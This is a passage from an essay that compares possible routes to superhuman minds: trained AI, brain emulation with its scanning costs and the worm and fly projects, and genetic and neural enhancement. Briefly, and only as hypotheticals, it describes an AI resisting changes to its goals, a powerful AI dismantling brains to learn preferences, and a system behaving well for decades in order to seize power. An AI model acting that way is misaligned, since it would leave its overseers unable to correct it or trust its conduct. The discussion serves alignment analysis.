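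Being able to read a system also doesn't help its makers choose the right goal for it. A hospital scheduling program designed to minimize the average wait can do very well by turning away patients who would have to wait a long time. The goal is wrong even though everyone can see it. Davis notes that people want many specific and complicated things, such as friendship, liberty, justice and sweets, and that nobody knows how to specify them. Trained language models have an advantage over transparent designed systems here, because they pick up a rough version of these values from human writing.

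One way around this is to write a simpler goal, such as *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let its creator change its preferences. Davis suggests that corrigibility ought to be much simpler to specify than all of human values, and less specific to humans. An alien that built an AI would also want it to be corrigible, whatever else the alien cared about, so a good definition might follow from general principles that any species could discover.

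No one has found that definition. An AI that pursues a goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because it would then stop pursuing the original one. Designers could instead make the AI uncertain about what it should want, so that it asks them. But then they have to specify how it should learn from their answers, and Davis points out that a powerful enough AI might find it more efficient to take their brains apart and work out how they would have answered every possible question.

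In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to accept human oversight, but Davis doubts that training on human writing can produce corrigibility in the full sense, since people don't accept correction that deeply from anyone. Children, for example, regularly disobey their parents. If members of another species did let others rewrite what they want, their records would be full of examples for a machine to imitate. A species more like ours would have to work out a theory of corrigibility, whether it meant to write the goal into code or train a network to have it.

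## Brain emulation

A species that couldn't work out how to give a machine good values could copy somebody who already had them. An accurate enough emulation of one person's brain would care about the same things as that person and act as they would have.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how people might emulate a brain in three steps: scan it, translate the scan into a model, and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote this roadmap after a workshop in Oxford with experts on neuroscience, microscopy and computing.

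### From tissue to software

The scan has to show every connection between neurons. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Most of the workshop participants therefore wanted images with a resolution of 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. Electron microscopes can achieve that resolution, but only in very thin slices of dead tissue. Technicians would have to preserve the brain chemically, slice it and photograph every slice, without losing or tearing any.

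Slicing destroys whatever the brain held only as temporary activity, such as a phone number someone was repeating under their breath. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to forget the time just before the scan but otherwise remain the same person. People have recovered from nearly drowning in icy water even after their brain activity stopped for a while.

In the translation step, software follows each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the points where one neuron passes signals to another), sorts the cells into types, and estimates how strongly each cell affects the next. A tracing mistake can split one neuron in two or merge two separate neurons. Estimating the strength of connections is even harder, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry.

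Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scan shows neuron A connecting to neuron B through six synapses. Each time A sends a pulse, called a spike, each synapse adds one unit of charge to B. The charge leaks away, halving every 10 milliseconds, and B spikes when it reaches 10 units. If A spikes twice, 5 milliseconds apart, B has about 4.2 units left from the first spike and gains 6 from the second, so it spikes. If A's spikes come 10 milliseconds apart, B reaches only 9 units and doesn't spike. With a threshold of 8, B would spike in both cases. The scan shows the six synapses, but not the threshold, the leak, or how much charge each synapse adds.

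Running the model takes a computer with enough memory to hold it and enough speed to update it thousands of times a second. The copy also needs a simulated body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation begin to think and perceive less well within days. Simulating these takes little computing power compared with simulating the brain. A copy made without the spinal cord would lose some of the body control the original person had learned, and might need months to relearn how to stand.

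Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that engineers can ignore everything in the brain below some level of detail. A program that imitates an old games console keeps track of the bits in the console's memory and ignores the electric currents underneath, because the currents affect the game only through the bits. Turbulent water has no such level, and predicting it means simulating the smallest swirls. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation probably won't work.

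### The size of the job

The most thorough recent survey is by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. It covers the animals that neuroscientists study most, including *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The table uses their storage estimates for images accurate to 10 nanometres in every direction. (The fly figure is a calculation at the same rate, for the synapse-rich tissue only. The human counts are Sandberg and Bostrom's round numbers.)

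| Animal | Neurons | Connections | Image storage, in terabytes | How much people have mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 7,600, including those to muscles | 4 to 12 | All of it, several times |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in one brain | 54.5 million | About 35 | All of it |
| Mouse | 70 million | About a trillion | 1 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 100 billion | About a million billion | 2 to 2.8 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |

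The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $10 trillion. Most of that money would pay people to correct tracing errors. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and checking the tracing would cost another $7 to $21 billion. Newer software makes perhaps a tenth as many of the important errors, which could reduce the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging.

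How much computing a human emulation needs depends on where the scale separation lies. These are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one in real time:

| What the model keeps track of | Memory, in terabytes | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| Each neuron's spikes and each connection's strength | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents along every branch | 10,000 | 10^22 |
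| Concentrations of chemicals in every branch as well | 1 million | 10^25 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

The 8,000 terabytes come from a million billion connections at 8 bytes each. (Multiplying the inputs for speed in the same row gives 10^19, ten times the stated figure.) Most of the workshop participants thought the right level was in the second, third or fourth row, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computing power. A computer emulating a brain at the level of voltages and currents would do as much arithmetic in about an hour as Meta did to train Llama 3.1, so a species with enough computing power for one emulation could also do a great deal of training.

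Computing power does not currently limit the work. A hobbyist's project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), simulates all 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord on a home graphics card, about one and a half times faster than real time. Each simulated neuron is about as simple as neuron B.

### Forty years with a worm

A team led by John White published the worm's wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens and pieced the map together from several worms. A laptop has enough computing power to simulate the worm's roughly 300 neurons, but nobody has yet produced a full emulation of the worm.

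The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and zigzags toward a chemical much as a real worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues rate both as real progress, but neither model can learn, whereas a real worm can learn which smells come with food.

The main problem is missing measurements. The worm's neurons are tiny, its body bends constantly, and researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few cells. No one has recorded 90% of its neurons at once. One group activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often went where the wiring diagram didn't predict. Chemicals that drift between cells outside the synapses carried some of these signals. The worm makes more than 300 kinds of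 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains. The failure to emulate the worm, which people often cite to show that emulation is hopeless, is therefore also evidence of how little anyone has tried. A species that cared more about emulation could have taken the missing measurements decades ago, at least in animals as simple as the worm.

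### A fly that walks but can't remember

Work on the fly has gone better than work on the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. People spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing for the map's first version, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

Philip Shiu and colleagues then tried about the simplest model that could work, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They gave every neuron the same threshold and the same leak. They set each connection's strength to its number of synapses times a single constant, which they picked by trial and error, and made the strength negative if the first neuron suppresses the second. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted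 which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some of its predictions in live flies by switching on the same neurons with light. The model also identified a small circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

A wiring diagram, with crude guesses for everything else, can predict a surprising amount. This may not hold for people. Mineault points out that much of a fly's behavior comes from its wiring, while much of the activity in a mammal's cortex comes from learning.

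In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a copy of the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that this fly can't form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of a male fly that also includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings. Soon after the map's public release in September 2026, people had virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

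Mineault looked at the code behind these demonstrations where he could find it, and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly was trained on one song and couldn't play others. Some projects trained a separate network on top of the fly's brain, or trained the fly's connections by backpropagation, so the original wiring hardly mattered.

The fly work is still well ahead of anything in mammals. In 2025, researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. It holds about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's brain, but nearly ten times as many synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of a mouse's brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that people could emulate animals with under a million neurons, such as bees, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from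 a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

### Copying somebody in particular

A wiring diagram lists which neurons connect to which. Shiu's model, built from such a list, behaves like a fly. Neither the diagram nor the model is a copy of an individual fly, because a copy would need that fly's memories and habits. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a good test, which is to teach an animal something, scan it, and see whether the emulation retains what the animal learned. No one has passed this test with any animal.

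Individual brains seem to differ partly where the differences would matter most. Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared the brains of two flies in *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2024). The strong connections mostly matched, but their exact strengths varied a lot. One fly had almost twice as many cells as the other of the most common type in the region that flies use for learning and memory.

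Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which imitates a person's behaviour, from an emulation, which produces that behaviour through the same internal causes as the original. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could write new entries in the right style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either remember or know that it had forgotten.

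A project at Stanford University falls between emulating a brain and training a model. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on brain data that scientists will collect over five years. The model would learn from brain data instead of text, but it would still be a trained system, and training would fill in whatever the recordings left out.

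### An unreadable mind with known values

Suppose a town emulates its most trusted doctor. In the forty years her neighbours have known her, she has kept their secrets, told them bad news honestly and turned down bribes. The emulation is a list of perhaps a million billion connection strengths, and no one in town can point to the ones that make her honest. By the definition used here, it is as opaque as Llama 3.1. But her neighbours have a good idea of what it will do, because they know her well.

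Sandberg and Bostrom's plan makes this possible because it requires little understanding of the brain. The engineers have to know how each part responds to its neighbours. They can then copy the brain without knowing why the parts are arranged as they are or how they produce a conscience, just as someone can photocopy a letter in a language they can't read.

Opacity and misalignment can therefore occur separately. The hospital scheduler that turned away slow patients had a bad goal that anyone could read, while the emulated doctor has good goals even though nobody can read them. Opacity is dangerous in a trained system mainly because its makers have no reliable way to learn its goals other than reading them. The makers of an emulation can also learn its goals reliably by knowing the person it was copied from.

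Forty years of good behaviour should count for more in her case than in a machine's, even though any record of behaviour fits many possible goals. Her neighbours only have to consider the goals a human mind might have, and they have met hundreds of humans and are human themselves. A human who is kind for forty years in order to seize power in the forty-first is possible but rare. We don't know how rare the equivalent is among trained networks.

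The town can also run tests on the copy that it could never run on the doctor. It can save the copy's state, offer her a bribe, restore her to the saved state, and offer a larger bribe. But she may well guess that she is being tested, and she may object to being restored.

An emulated person can be well known without being obedient or even good. The makers might want a tireless medical assistant, but the doctor they emulate might want to see her grandchildren. Like other people, she wouldn't be fully corrigible. Her neighbours have seen how she behaves as one doctor among many, with a body that gets tired and colleagues who can report her, but never how she behaves with a thousand copies of herself.

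### How a copy could go wrong

A copy could talk like the doctor and remember her patients, yet want different things. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and stop when they come off them. Their memories and manners stay much the same. Dopamine is one of more than 200 known chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that an emulation will also need some that nobody has discovered. If an engineer set the level of one of these chemicals slightly too high, the doctor's friends might accept the copy after an hour's conversation but no longer accept it after a year.

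Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones include a species-generic emulation, which can do everything a human can but isn't a copy of any particular person. Engineers might build one before they can faithfully copy an individual, since they could fill gaps in a scan with averages from other people. But the resulting mind would have no history that anyone could check, so it would lose much of the advantage of copying.

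Owners could also spoil a good copy by deliberately changing it. A company might make a thousand copies of an emulated programmer, change each one slightly at random, keep whichever finishes the most work, and repeat. This is search, like the tic-tac-toe program from earlier, and it would select for more work whether or not the programmer's values survived. After enough rounds, the company would have an opaque optimizer with unknown goals, and could infer very little about them from the original programmer's good character.

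Speed adds another difficulty. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a person would live a century in about five weeks. Nobody has seen what a human being is like after several hundred years, and an emulation would reach that age within months, leaving its supervisors little time to respond.

### Hanson's economy and Shulman's superorganisms

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson applies ordinary economics to a world where emulations, which he calls ems, arrive before any other kind of machine matches human intelligence. Employers can copy a worker as easily as a file, so they copy the best ones many times, and wages fall to roughly the cost of running the hardware. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. An em with a small job can make a copy of itself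 that works for a few hours and then ends or retires.

Hanson assumes strong competition and little regulation, but a species that could keep agreements might forbid much of what he describes. He also assumes that emulation comes before trained AI, which is not what happened on Earth, though it might happen to a species whose neuroscience got ahead of its computing. For alignment, the most important feature of his scenario is that the ems are copied from so few people. If a billion workers, soldiers and officials were copies of one woman, her values would have more influence than those of any ruler in history, and so would any flaw in them that didn't matter when there was only one of her. Everyone else would have good reason to worry even if every copy were faithful.

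Most people would object to a job that ended with their deletion, but Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, that a copy might accept one if it cared about the aims it shared with its fellow copies and not about its own survival. A group of such copies can test one saved state thoroughly, start every worker from it, and delete each worker before its loyalties have time to change. It also needs fewer guards against cheating and doesn't have to pay for retirement. Shulman calls these groups superorganisms, by analogy with ant colonies. Their advantages are large, so they would tend to outcompete ordinary ems and make up more and more of the population.

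He thought superorganisms could raise the risk that someone overrides everyone else's values, since a group whose members never defect could carry out a coup. They might also help rivals trust each other. For example, two countries could agree on an inspector both had tested, and use fresh copies of that inspector to check each other's weapons.

A cautious species might make only a few emulations, of careful people, and have them work on the theory of safe machines. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers a similar hope, that emulations could scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period. This use needs few copies and modest speeds, so it avoids most of the problems that worry readers of Hanson and Shulman. But it works only if the emulations come before somebody trains or designs something more capable.

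### Knowing half of how a brain works

Research on emulation could also produce a dangerous machine before it produces a copy of anyone. The human cortex has a similar structure across much of its area, so someone who learned how a small patch is wired, and how its connections change with experience, might build a powerful learning system out of many such patches. Sandberg and Bostrom mention this as a way for emulation research to help AI. The system would have a brain's ability to learn but nobody's memories or character. Its makers would have to train it and face all the problems of setting a trained system's goals.

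This is a real possibility because it requires much less brain tissue than a faithful copy. One cubic millimetre might be enough to reveal the pattern, whereas copying the doctor requires her whole brain, about a million cubic millimetres.

Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulating a brain requires a little understanding, but not zero. This weakens the reply that researchers could finish an emulation with only a list of parts and local rules, without discovering how intelligence works. Eon's fly suggests where understanding will be needed. It currently lacks rules for how connections change, and those rules are probably the most useful thing that a builder of learning machines could learn from a brain.

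The worry also depends on which technology comes last. If a species has fast computers and good models of neurons but not microscopes that can scan a whole brain, someone could use what it knows to build a brain-like learner before those microscopes exist. If it has the scans but lacks good models of neurons, it may be able to run a copy soon after it develops them. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that emulation could then arrive quite suddenly, which would give the species less time to prepare.

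A brain-like machine might be easier to align, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people support emulation research partly for this reason. The machine might well share its makers' concepts, but it might not share their goals, which also depend on hunger, affection, fear of strangers and other drives that a patch of cortex may not contain.

The worry mostly no longer applies on Earth, because engineers built capable AI using only a few ideas from the brain. More knowledge of brains could still improve those systems, but it can no longer be what first makes them possible. The worry is more serious for a species with excellent neuroscience and no trained AI yet.

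### Nervous systems that would be easier to copy

Some animals on Earth are much easier to study than others, for reasons that could apply to a whole technological species. Young zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work through a microscope. The fish also breathe through their skin for about their first two weeks, so researchers can hold them still in a gel without suffocating them. If the species imagined earlier had transparent skulls or large nerve cells, its scientists could measure their own neurons more easily and would need to guess far fewer thresholds and leaks.

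Brains that signal with spikes are probably easier to copy. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a model may be able to ignore much of the chemistry behind it. Many of the worm's neurons instead send signals that vary smoothly in strength. If a species' thoughts depended on smooth signals, or on chemicals drifting between cells, there might be no level of detail that a model could safely leave out. Wiring diagrams of its brains would also omit much of what those brains were doing.

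Small brains can still be hard to scan. A fly has about 7.4 synapses in each cubic micrometre of its synapse-rich tissue, compared with less than one in mammalian cortex, so scanning errors must be smaller if its fibres are to be traced correctly. An animal is easier to copy if its neurons are concentrated in one compact brain. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so an engineer who copied only the part between its eyes would leave out much of its nervous system.

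If members of a species were born with nearly identical wiring that changed little afterward, their scientists could combine measurements from thousands of individuals, as people do with worms, and one good model would be close to a copy of everybody. A species that learned as much as humans do would need a separate scan for each person. Human long-term memories seem to survive as physical changes in the brain, which is why emulation from slices of a dead brain might work. A species that held its memories only as continuous activity would lose them at death, so its engineers would have to scan a living brain.

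## Self-enhancement

A species could also try to improve the brains it already has. It could choose or change its children's genes, use drugs and other medical treatments, or connect brains to machines. Nobody would need to understand how the resulting minds work, because they would mostly grow as the species' minds always have.

Under the definition used here, enhancement counts as a route only if it produces minds more capable than any natural one. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15 points. If ability follows a bell curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people would be about 95 points above average. No test is reliable that far above average, so 95 points is only a rough guide to how much enhancement would be needed.

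### Food and drugs

The easiest gains come from removing whatever impairs the brain. *SRG 4*, an online discussion of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes an estimate that correcting iodine deficiency adds 3 to 4 IQ points on average. One reader calculated that falling lead levels may have added about 5 points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and early 1990s. These measures are cheap and their benefits are large, but the gains are limited because a child who already has enough iodine doesn't benefit from more.

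Drugs have done less for healthy people. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. The volunteers tried harder on the stimulants but chose worse. One reason to expect this is that if a simple chemical change made brains much better with few drawbacks, natural selection would probably have made it already.

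### Choosing among ten embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors can fertilize several eggs outside the body and choose which embryo to implant. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis, the first child whose parents chose an embryo by such scores was born in mid-2020.

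Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 how much this could raise intelligence. Their reasoning comes down to a formula that animal breeders also use:

expected gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *i* is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group exceeds the group's average. For the best of ten it is 1.54. The predictor's accuracy, *r*, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and *s* is the spread among siblings in the genetic influences that the score tries to predict. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 points for *s*. If common variants explain half the variance in IQ, and the genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people, then *s* is 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

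Real predictors are much less accurate. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reported in 2025 that a combined score explained 12% of the variance in general ability at age 25. If common variants could explain 50%, *r* is √(0.12 / 0.50), or 0.49, and the gain falls to 5.7 points.

Even that is too high, because the 12% comes from comparing people in different families. Some scores pick up genes that are more common in well-off families, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that this doesn't help parents choose between siblings. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) tested this with almost 5,000 British children in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*. Once they took the parents' genes into account, scores for education and for its cognitive component still predicted the children's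 IQ, but less strongly, and the education score lost more. According to the historian Emily Merchant in a UC Davis article, an education score explains about 15% of the variance in schooling among unrelated white Americans and about 5% among siblings, so its accuracy falls by some 40%. If a score for general ability loses between 10% and 40% of its accuracy, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 3.4 to 5.1 points.

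One company that sells embryo tests claims that its score has a correlation of about 0.46 with general ability among siblings, which would mean a gain of about 7 points. Outsiders can't check the claim because the company keeps secret how it calculates the score.

Better polygenic scores would help, but estimates of how much vary. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score at about 6 IQ points, while *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 9. The first assumes that common variants explain 14% of the variance within families, and the second assumes about a third. The gain depends on the square root of that share, so the estimates differ less than the assumptions do.

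The gain grows slowly as embryos are added. The selection intensity is 1.54 for the best of ten, 2.51 for the best of a hundred and 3.24 for the best of a thousand, so a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. A typical round of treatment yields only about five usable embryos, and the best one may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled such losses for two groups of patients and found that they cut a nominal gain of 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

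Parents cannot count on the average gain either. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) describes an optimistic case in which the chosen embryo has an expected IQ of 106. The child's actual IQ would still have a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below 100. The paper also examines 28 large families with adult children. In most of them, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest.

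The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that this kind of screening was not ready for clinical use, even for disease, and its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) rules out using it to select nonmedical traits. Live Science (2026) carried a similar criticism, that the scores usually don't reliably predict one person's future.

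A gain of a few IQ points would matter more to a society than to a family. If every child gained 5 points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, but these people would be no cleverer than the cleverest people alive now.

### Changing genes directly

Embryo selection can only choose among the genetic combinations that two parents produce. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for going further, estimates that even the best of 500 embryos would be only about 12 points above the parents. It compares selection to tossing sets of coins and keeping the best set, when turning some of the coins over would work far better. Gene editing is like turning the coins over, because it changes DNA at chosen places.

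It is hard to know which places to edit. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a variant with no effect on a trait can still predict it by lying near one that does affect it. Such a variant is useful in a score, but editing it would not change the trait. Suppose, with invented figures, that editing a variant that affects the trait adds 0.2 points, and that half of the chosen variants have no effect. Then 500 edits would add 50 points, if none of them damaged anything else.

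Medicine is still far from making 500 edits. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an edit made specially for him, which corrected a single DNA letter in some of his liver cells. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company's product competes with gene editing, but the technical obstacles are real.

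### Waiting for children to grow up

Small gains can add up if selected children grow up, have children with one another and select again. At 5 points a round, raising the average by 95 points would take 19 rounds. The gain per round would probably shrink, because selection uses up variation and the scores become less accurate as people grow less like those whose data produced them. The table doesn't account for this decline. Its last column assumes a laboratory method that produces a new generation of embryos every six months.

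| Age at which the species has children | One round | Five rounds | 19 rounds | 19 rounds in a laboratory, then growing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 10 years | 38 years | 11.5 years |
| 25 years, as for humans | 25 years | 125 years | 475 years | 34.5 years |
| 60 years | 60 years | 300 years | 1,140 years | 69.5 years |

On Earth, Turing's paper on child machines came 76 years, or about three human generations, before the AI of 2026. The child born in 2020 is now six and won't turn 25 until 2045. The best AI score on the third ARC-AGI test rose from almost zero to about 70% in less time than a human pregnancy takes.

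A species that matured in two years could fit 38 generations into the same 76 years, while the species that matured at sixty would have raised one selected generation. The faster species might not need to read genes, since it could wait for its young to grow up, test them, and breed from the best, as people do with dogs. If its females laid 10,000 eggs at a time and it could test them all, selecting the best of 10,000 would give a selection intensity of 3.85, two and a half times that of selecting the best of ten.

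Earth years may be the wrong unit for this comparison, though. Creatures that grow up in two years might die before learning enough to do science, and those that take sixty might also develop computers slowly. Enhancement comes first only if a species' generations are short compared with the time it takes to build better computers.

### Eggs made in a laboratory

In 2009, Shulman described a way to select embryos over many generations without waiting for each generation to grow up, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less. They would then combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Only the last generation would need to grow up, so 19 human rounds would take about ten years, plus 25 for the children to become adults.

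The method has drawbacks even in theory. Repeated crossing within a small group causes inbreeding, so scientists would need many donors or would have to use some of their selection to remove harmful variants. The children would also be less closely related to the couples who raised them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

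The hard part of iterated selection is making the eggs, which would have to work reliably many times in a row. In 2016, Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the lab and produced healthy pups. In 2023, a group led by Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from the cells of male mice, and seven of 630 embryos became pups. Human cells are proving harder. In 2025, a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and got the eggs to discard about half the chromosomes, as an egg normally must. About 9% of the fertilized eggs developed for roughly six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes.

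### What brain implants add

In trials, electronic links to the brain mostly help people who can no longer move or speak as they intend. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. They implanted 256 electrodes in his brain and trained software to turn his attempts to speak into text. The software got about 97% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and he could converse at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary speech. Noland Arbaugh, who in 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, uses his to move a cursor and play chess.

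These implants restore a channel of communication without changing how the person thinks. The man in Card's trial, for example, already knew what he wanted to say. Healthy people's eyes, ears and hands already work well, and according to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks implants would struggle to compete with them, carry serious health risks, and leave the brain's other bottlenecks in place. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read a 10,000-word mathematical proof but may need weeks to understand it, so an implant that delivered the text instantly would save only the 40 minutes.

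A 2018 experiment came closer to changing how well a brain works. Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while epilepsy patients did a memory task. They then stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's successful attempts, and scores rose by about a third. The test was narrow, the patients already had electrodes for medical reasons, and many had poor memories.

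An implant could also connect someone to a machine that does the hard thinking. Most of the added intelligence is then in the machine, as one reader in *SRG 4* said of teams of people and AI, and somebody still has to train or design that machine. The person gets answers sooner but may be no better at judging them.

Bostrom doubts that linking brains would let people download thoughts from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. A species whose brains were all wired almost identically might be able to do this, and could perhaps join several brains into one larger mind.

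### Whether enhanced minds would keep their values

A child chosen from ten embryos is one her parents could have had by chance. She has the usual human drives and grows up among people who can teach her, argue with her and love her. Her values therefore give no special reason for worry, unlike those of a newly trained machine.

The slow pace of self-enhancement also helps, because a society can change its methods between generations. Nobody can rewrite an enhanced person's goals, and she may resist correction as much as anyone does. But if the first selected children grew up cold or unhappy, later parents could choose differently, and the first group would be too few and too ordinary in ability to stop them.

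Both advantages weaken as the gains grow. Genes often affect several traits, so selecting for one can change others. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found that, among siblings, higher genetic scores for autism went with slightly higher general ability at 16. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* is more reassuring, reporting that variants linked to higher intelligence usually go with less disease. Neither shows how selection would affect traits that nobody has measured well, such as kindness.

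If kindness were as heritable as intelligence and had a genetic correlation of −0.1 (an invented figure) with it, one round of selection would lower average kindness by about 0.03 standard deviations, too little to notice. Nineteen rounds would lower it by about 0.63, leaving the average enhanced person less kind than about 74% of people today. Makers could include kindness in the score, but they would then be selecting for whatever their kindness test measures.

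Nineteen rounds in a laboratory would also be a search, like training, and the makers wouldn't see an adult until the end. So the technique that could make enhancement fast enough to matter would also keep them from watching each generation grow up and correcting course.

Keeping evolved values isn't always reassuring, because they include ambition and loyalty to one's own group. On Earth, enhancement would probably go first to people who could pay for it. According to Merchant, the education score predicts almost nothing among people of colour, so even free access wouldn't help many families. Countries that expected their rivals to enhance children might do the same before they knew the results, which would make a cautious pace hard to keep.

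### Enhancement as an alternative to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and they have suggested using the time to make people smarter. They hope that much smarter people could solve alignment, partly because such people would recognize when a plan wasn't going to work. They also think it helps to start from human minds, which already have something like human values. A reader in *SRG 4* similarly argued that extreme enhancement could produce people able to deal with threats to humanity's survival, provided humanity lasted until they grew up. But the reader didn't think enhancement was worth taking money from AI safety, which had little funding at the time.

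Musk has given a different reason for Neuralink, which is that people will need a close connection to AI to avoid being left behind. This assumes that the main limit on people keeping up with AI is the connection between brain and computer.

Another reader in *SRG 4* objected that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. Building AI could be one of them, and Bostrom expected enhanced people to do it sooner. Extra intelligence might still help alignment more than it helps training, because training already works without much understanding, while alignment needs more of it. But much of the recent progress in AI seems to have come from better methods, and cleverer people would find those faster too.

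The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A third reader replaced "machine" with "person" and asked whether the argument still worked. It mostly does, including the worry about control.

Enhancement can replace AI only if a species agrees not to train powerful systems in the meantime. For humans, that agreement would have to hold for about 25 years before the first enhanced adults started work. A species that matured in two years could have enhanced adults at work before most of its research projects had finished.

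## Which route comes first, and what the mixture implies

The routes are rivals in time, and a simple model of waiting helps to show which of them would win.

### A race at constant rates

Suppose each route has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. With invented figures, let training take 50 years on average, emulation 100 and self-enhancement 200, all counted from the same date. Training then has a rate of 1/50, or 2% a year, emulation has 1% and self-enhancement 0.5%. In any one year, the chance that one of the three arrives is about 3.5%, and 2 of those 3.5 points belong to training. So training comes first 2/3.5, or 57%, of the time, emulation 29% and self-enhancement 14%. In general:

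chance that a route comes first = its rate / the sum of all the rates

Slow routes come first more often in this model than one might expect. If we add careful design, also with an average wait of 200 years, the rates sum to 4% and training's share drops to exactly 50%. Training would still be twice as fast as the next fastest route, but it would not come first for most species, so it would not be a convergent route.

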